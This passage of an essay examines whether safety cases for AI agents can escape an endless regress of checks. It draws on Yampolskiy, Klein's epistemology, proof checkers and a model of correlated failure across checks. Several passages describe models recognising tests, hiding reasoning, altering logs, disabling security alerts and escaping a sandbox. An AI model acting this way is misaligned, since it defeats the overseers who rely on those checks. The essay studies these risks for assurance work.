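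Their first document, the understanding basis, supplements the safety case by explaining why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. The argument must be coherent, rest on evidence, and either agree with outside sources or explain why it differs. Its simplifications must also be "true enough" for the decision. For example, the invented company might treat each of the agent's tasks as separate. This is false, because the agent works on related tasks in the same files. The simplification may be harmless in a rough estimate of how often the agent leaks by accident, but it would be seriously misleading if the agent could spread a leak over several tasks.

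The decision-maker writes the second document, a personal understanding statement. Its top claim is that they understand enough to make this decision on this basis. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for framing the decision this way. A mistake about the framing can make the rest irrelevant. For example, the head of security might understand perfectly why a monitored agent is safe enough with confidential files but never have asked whether it needs them.

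On each subject, decision-makers should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would follow if something changed, think of objections, and say how the case could be revised. Barrett and colleagues suggest tests for this, such as having a decision-maker defend the case without help from AI or find the flaw in a plausible piece of automated reasoning.

Nobody can master every part of a large case, so the statement separates what the decision-maker can personally explain and defend from what they take on trust, and gives reasons for that trust. It also lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The head of security may not need to know how the monitor works internally if its measured recall is enough, but they do need to know whether staged leaks resemble real ones. If they can't judge that, they have to resolve the question,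 defer to somebody for a stated reason, or decline to decide.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In the first, an invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme, and used Google DeepMind's case as a component. The second scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They chose it because the uncertainty and the stakes are far greater, and its support has to come largely from theory instead of measurements on a working system.

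They report that they could apply the method to both, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system, the safety argument and the decision. They also found that companies like RobotCorp would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, which AI developers don't currently provide.

But the trials were exercises by the method's own authors, without a real company or a real deployment. They also admit that nobody took the tests of understanding they devised. So they have shown that people can write these documents, but not that the tests can distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has rehearsed it. The regress also arises here, since the personal statement is a small assurance case, and a reviewer can ask why its tests deserve trust. Its advantage over an ordinary signature is that an auditor could see where the decision-maker's own knowledge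 ends.

### Arguments that fit together too well

A person can understand an argument thoroughly and still be wrong, because its parts may agree with each other without matching anything outside it. Barrett and colleagues warn about this "pathological coherence". Company myths, excuses invented afterwards and over-polished safety cases can all be highly coherent, often because people left out facts that didn't fit.

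They suggest questions for detecting this. Has the author excluded awkward facts or glossed over experts who disagree? Does the case hold together only because the author has narrowed the system's boundary? Anthropic's survey shows what the question about experts could catch. Five of 16 people initially disagreed, but the report said that none did. There may have been good reasons for each change, but a decision-maker who read only the final sentence would not know about the changes.

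The company could answer the question about boundaries by narrowing its claim about the coding agent's monitor to readable leaks. But if the head of security still remembers the case as "the monitor catches leaks", the narrower wording makes the argument more coherent without making the agent any safer.

Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to record any unease about a case and look for its cause. If the unease remains after they investigate, it becomes a formal defeater. This lets people say that something seems wrong before they can say what it is, but it won't help if a fluent document has put the decision-maker at ease.

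### Accepting a risk without settling the doubt

The obvious objection to ending the regress with a person is that the agent is just as likely to have recognised its tests after the head of security signs as before. Acceptance stops further questions, and a company may come to treat the signature as though it had answered them.

The usual reply is that the head of security has to decide anyway. Keeping the agent out of use is also a choice with its own drawbacks, and nobody can prove that either choice is right. We can reasonably ask that a particular person with the power to refuse has seen the open doubts, judged them tolerable, and will have to explain that judgement later.

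I think the reply explains well how to decide responsibly, but it gives no additional reason to believe the system is safe.

A good signature records who judged the risk tolerable and why, but it adds no evidence for the safety claim.

Accountability can still improve the evidence indirectly. People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to ask harder questions before making it, provided they can refuse approval. OpenAI's rule that any of several senior managers can veto a training run is meant to give those managers that power. An approval is also easier to defend if it expires. The head of security could approve the agent for three months and name the findings that would reopen the decision sooner, such as a leak that the monitor missed.

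This works best when the person who accepts the risk also bears much of the harm. If the coding agent leaks, the company loses customers and the head of security may lose their job. If a frontier model contributed to a catastrophe, most victims would be people who never agreed to the risk, and there might be nobody left who could hold the decision-maker to account. The company also profits from going ahead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied how fast its research was accelerating.

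The company also usually decides whether it has reached its own limits. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, after reading METR's November study, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the team. An outside reviewer can publish such an opinion but can't make the company act on it. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which may ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should at least do so next time. The case for giving the final decision to someone who answers to the public is much stronger for risks that fall mainly on the public than for a coding agent inside one company.

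## Does the regress make assurance of advanced AI impossible?

However carefully the head of security decides, some people think that nobody could ever have good enough grounds for approving an advanced AI system. The argument runs as follows:

1. A check supports a claim only if a further check has shown that the first one works.
2. Nobody can complete an endless chain of checks.
3. Checks that support each other in a circle prove nothing.
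4. So nobody can show that an advanced AI system is safe.

The first premise prevents a chain of checks from ending with one that hasn't itself been checked, and the other two rule out the remaining branches of Agrippa's trilemma. If all three are true, the conclusion follows. The same argument would apply to a bridge, since none of the premises mentions AI. The word "show" could mean either proving something beyond all doubt or giving people enough confidence to act. The argument is more plausible on the first reading, but its conclusion would make safety cases useless only on the second.

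### Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has defended a version of this argument for years. His *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) defines a verifier as anything that checks a proof step by step, such as a mathematician, a community of mathematicians or a program. Verifiers make mistakes, so each one needs another verifier to check it. He quotes Cristian Calude and colleagues, who point out that we eventually run out of agents to do the checking, and that all of them could have made a mistake. A program that verified itself wouldn't help, because an error in it might make it report that it was correct. The last verifier is usually a human, whose mind nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy treats software as a special case of proof and AI as a special case of software, and concludes that completely accurate verification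 of AI is impossible even in theory.

He also concedes that each further check raises the probability of correctness, and he expects probabilistic methods to give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". In his acknowledgements he adds that his own argument is open to the same doubt, so it is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is", which is the basis on which people accept almost everything they believe.

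His later work explains why he doesn't find this reassuring. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we can at best make AI safer, never 100 per cent safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks people may get only one attempt at controlling it. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, extends the argument to monitoring by a person or another AI. His definition requires the monitor to predict an advanced system's capabilities before they appear, for every possible input. The coding agent's monitor has the easier job of recognising a leak when it happens.

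One of Yampolskiy's examples is a problem for the general argument. His 2022 paper describes a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses as fully controllable, explainable and safe, because people can verify its source code. But the regress applies to that program too, since somebody might have misread the code and somebody else would have to check the reading. Yampolskiy is surely right about the program, so the regress alone can't make a system unverifiable. If advanced AI is unverifiable, it must be because of some other feature.

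### Foundationalism and the first premise

Foundationalists hold that we may accept some things without a further reason, which contradicts the first premise. Aristotle argued for this view, and Peter Klein, who rejects it, reconstructs the argument in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning* (2007). If all knowledge came from reasoning, our reasons would go on forever, repeat themselves, or begin with something we had merely assumed. None of these could give us knowledge. Since we do know things, some of our knowledge must come from something other than reasoning. Aristotle also thought that people who demand a reason for everything show by their actions that they don't mean it. In the same way, a reviewer who questions every tool the company used still trusts their own eyes when reading its report.

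In a safety case, a foundation might be the observation that the script flagged nothing in 300 transcripts, which Bloomfield and colleagues would call an agreed fact. Klein (2005), in *Infinitism's Take on Justification, Knowledge, Certainty and Skepticism*, objects that a foundation must have some feature that entitles it to stand without support. We can then ask whether this belief has that feature, and whether beliefs that have it are likely to be true. Answering "yes" gives a further reason, so the chain has not ended, and any other answer makes the foundation look arbitrary.

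A belief can have support before anyone gives a further reason for it, although Klein is right that we can always ask for one. An engineer who sees a zero on the screen has a good reason to believe that the script reported zero, even if nobody has tested the engineer's eyesight. The first premise is therefore too strong, and it is more reasonable to match the effort to the risk, as Hawkins and colleagues do. Foundationalism helps most with simple observations, but the serious doubts about AI, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested, are about how to interpret those observations.

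Klein grants that dogs, security devices and people who can tell the sex of chicks have a sort of knowledge, because they detect things reliably even though they can't give reasons. Likewise, a monitor could be excellent even if nobody could show that it was. The regress limits what people can establish about a system, but it doesn't make the system more dangerous. This doesn't help a developer much, because a safety case is meant to establish that the system is safe.

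### Coherentism and mutual support

Coherentists reject the third premise. Aristotle had objected to circular proof because a claim cannot come both before and after itself. Klein points out that this objection assumes justification passes from one belief to the next. A coherentist can say instead that a belief is justified because it belongs to a set of beliefs that fit together. Klein still thinks this is a form of foundationalism, since the set's coherence directly justifies every belief in it, and we can ask why a coherent set should be true.

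Mutual support can still be very strong. Suppose the company has two records of how many files the coding agent sent out last week, a transcript and a network log. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and a wrong record is equally likely to give any of 100 other numbers. If the two records agree, the chance that they are right is over 99.9 per cent, even without a third record, because two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number.

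Each record had some credibility before anybody compared them, so the example doesn't show that pure coherentism is right. If both had been random guesses, their agreement would leave only about a 1 per cent chance that they were right. Their agreement also counts as evidence only if they could have differed. If the agent could write to both, it could make them match whatever it had sent. So the third premise is correct about checks that are supported only by each other, but wrong about partly reliable checks that fail independently.

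### Infinitism and the second premise

Klein's own view, infinitism, is that a fully justified belief needs an endless supply of non-repeating reasons. He accepts the second premise, that nobody can complete an endless chain, but denies that anybody has to. He compares justifying a belief to gaining a reputation for honesty, which grows with each honest act and doesn't require an infinite number of them. A belief likewise becomes better justified as we give more reasons for it, and the context determines how many are enough.

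Klein illustrates this with two people who both believe that a woman called Dunnit is a murderer, because her fingerprints are on the gun and she had a motive and an opportunity. Only one of them has investigated and can give reasons for these reasons. Klein thinks that both beliefs have some justification but that only the investigator's could be fully justified. Similarly, if two companies each report catching 95 out of 100 staged leaks, but only one can explain how it chose the leaks, that company has the better case.

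Infinitism seems to describe good reviewing well, since reviewers stop for now but remain willing to start again. But a real safety case may not have an endless supply of reasons. Klein doesn't claim to know that any belief has one, although he takes the progress of science as some evidence. He considers an endless chain that anyone could write down: a claim, then the claim that it is true, then the claim that *that* is true, and so on. He replies that these reasons would soon become too complicated for anybody to grasp, so they couldn't justify a belief. The company would run out of useful answers long before that point.

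More reasons also don't guarantee enough confidence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg showed that chains of uncertain checks usually converge, but they can converge on a figure too low for the decision. Klein thinks that no belief can be absolutely certain, because we can always ask for more reasons. He and Yampolskiy therefore agree that certainty is unattainable, but they differ over how much that matters.

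### A small program that checks a very large proof

Mathematics is a good test of the first premise, because computers now produce proofs that nobody could read. Yampolskiy mentions one from 2016 that takes up 200 terabytes. People can still have good reason to trust such a proof if a program has checked every step.

Checking a formal proof is routine, even though finding one may take great ingenuity, because each step must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. In the proof assistant HOL Light, a core of roughly 400 lines of code applies those rules, and nothing counts as a theorem unless the core has produced it. The rest of the software, which searches for proofs, can be large and unreliable. A mistake there might prevent it from finding a proof, but shouldn't make the core accept an invalid one. The core stays the same size however long the proof is, and it is short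 enough for several people to read in full.

So a check can be far simpler than the thing it checks, and a further check on it can be easier still. We still have to trust the checker's core, the rules and axioms it applies, and the compiler and computer that run it. Running a second checker, written by other people, on a different machine reduces most of these doubts. Somebody still has to read the formal statement and judge whether it means what the mathematician intended. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning to beware of bugs in a program that he had only proved correct, not tried.

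Yampolskiy also asks whether an attack on a verifier could be hidden in the proof it is examining. This is a sensible question to ask about AI, because a system rewarded for any proof the checker accepts might find a bug that no mathematician would have come across. A second checker would probably reject the proof, unless it had the same bug.

### What Gödel's theorem forbids

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Such a system cannot prove that it is consistent, that is, that it will never derive a contradiction. Applied to a proof checker, the theorem rules out using the checker's logic to prove that same logic consistent.

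Gödel's theorem takes away little assurance. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be no reason to trust a system. The theorem also allows a different system to prove the first one consistent. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to prove the consistency of its own logic without the axiom of infinity. To prove the consistency of the full logic, he added a stronger axiom. Someone can doubt that axiom, so the regress continues, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that the axiom is false or that any particular checked proof contains a mistake.

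Yampolskiy quotes a related worry based on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This might prevent an AI from proving that a successor using the same logic is safe. It is an obstacle for a system that relies only on its own proofs, but people reviewing the successor can use other evidence, including tests and proofs in a different logic.

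Several recent papers prove similar limits. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an accurate and trusted system cannot also reason at human level about whether programs halt, and describes its proof as a restatement of Gödel's. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that if a fixed verifier never certifies a false statement, some AI interactions that comply with a policy will be too complex for it to certify.

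A developer can work within that second limit by refusing whatever the verifier can't certify, though this would rule out some harmless uses. If the verifier could certify almost nothing useful, the developer would be tempted to go without the verifier.

Rice's theorem raises that problem more sharply. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and safety is such a property. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, answers that we don't have to judge an arbitrary machine, because we can design one whose safety we can verify. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will happen. He notes that a leading AI conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop only 100. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have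 at most a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI.

Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to how a company will build its systems, since a few people can set rules that everyone else has to follow. But there is better support for Yampolskiy's doubt than these figures. Developers train today's models instead of writing them to a specification, and nobody can state precisely what "safe" would mean for everything a model might do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the design behind most language models, is extremely hard in the worst case. It concludes that general guarantees are infeasible, although narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Proof checking is therefore a good answer to the regress where people can write down exactly what they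 want, but it helps much less with a general-purpose agent.

### From no certainty to no confidence

The weak conclusion of the impossibility argument is that nobody can be certain an advanced AI is safe. This is true, but nobody can be certain that a bridge or an aircraft is safe either, or that a published proof is correct. The strong conclusion is that nobody can be confident enough in an advanced AI's safety to deploy it. Yampolskiy moves from the weak conclusion to the strong one by claiming that, for existential risks, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

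Taken literally, that claim would put a system with a one in ten million chance of causing extinction in the same class as one with a one in two chance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs his reasoning from an interview, gives a more persuasive version, in which permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

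Risk accumulates over time, but the total depends heavily on the yearly risk. A yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century, while a yearly risk of one in ten million adds up to only about one in 100,000. Safety also doesn't require software without bugs, because a bug may be harmless or another safeguard may contain it. Having only one chance is a very good reason to demand more confidence than we would for a bridge, but not to demand certainty.

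To reach the strong conclusion, the argument needs another premise: that all the available checks can fail together, and that nobody can show the chance of this to be low enough. Suppose a system has a probability d of being dangerous before any checks. With probability c, a dangerous system has some feature that defeats every check. Otherwise each check misses the danger independently with probability m. If a safe system always passes, the probability that a system is dangerous after passing n checks is:

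d[c + (1 − c)mⁿ] / {d[c + (1 − c)mⁿ] + 1 − d}

The table uses invented figures of one in ten for both d and m.

| Chance that one cause defeats every check (c) | Chance of danger after 5 checks | Chance of danger after 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | About 1 in 900,000 | Below 1 in a billion billion |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 820,000 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 50 | About 1 in 450 | About 1 in 450 |
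| 1 in 2 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 19 |
| Certain | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If the checks are independent, Yampolskiy's concession is right and the company can get as much assurance as it likes by adding more of them. With even a one in 50 chance of a shared failure, the next 15 checks add almost no assurance. His concession is then too generous, and the possibility of a shared failure supports his pessimism much better than the regress does. A risk of one in 450 might be acceptable for a leak of confidential files, but it would be far too high for a catastrophe. Whether assurance is possible therefore depends on the system, the checks and the harm.

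### Could every check fail at once?

One main reason to take the added premise more seriously for AI than for bridges is that AI systems increasingly check other AI systems. An AI monitor avoids some of Yampolskiy's objections to human oversight, such as slow reactions, but the model, its monitor and its testing software may share a blind spot.

The second reason is that the system may influence the checks on it. Unlike a bridge, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, hide its reasoning or alter a log. In the reconstruction of Yampolskiy's argument, a system that modifies itself can also store parts of its code elsewhere, where an inspector would miss them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also argues formally that any check simple enough to carry out captures limited information about the system, and that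 misalignment can enter through what the check leaves out. This establishes that a hidden problem is possible, but not how likely one is, or whether several checks that capture different information would all miss it.

Developers can test parts of the premise, for example by planting 1,000 problems and running two checks on all of them. If each check missed 100 and the checks were independent, about ten problems would escape both. If 80 escaped both, that would support the premise, while a figure near ten would count against it. Like other tests, such a trial can reveal a large shared weakness, but it can't establish that failures are as rare as they must be when one could be catastrophic.

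A harder trial would use systems that try to avoid detection. One team could train several models to pursue hidden aims, and a second team, without knowing which models these were, could apply every check the company relies on. The company could also reward a model for disabling its safeguards in a closed environment and count how many safeguards a single action disabled. The premise would gain support if models often defeated all the checks, especially if they did so more often with each new generation. It would lose support if checks that work in different ways kept catching what the others missed.

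Real incidents give mixed evidence on whether safeguards fail together. The OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts disabled a check without meaning to escape detection. In the September incident, the sandbox failed but the monitors caught the escape, so those two safeguards did not fail together.

Behavioural tests could not identify a system that behaved perfectly until it could defeat every check, because until then its results would match those of a safe system. Someone who reads every clean result as concealment and every bad result as danger has made the added premise impossible to refute. The possibility is still worth guarding against, and the most useful checks are those whose results the system can't change by behaving well, such as inspecting its training data or recording its network traffic on separate equipment that it can't reach. Evidence that a model could get around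 those checks too would strongly support the added premise for that model.
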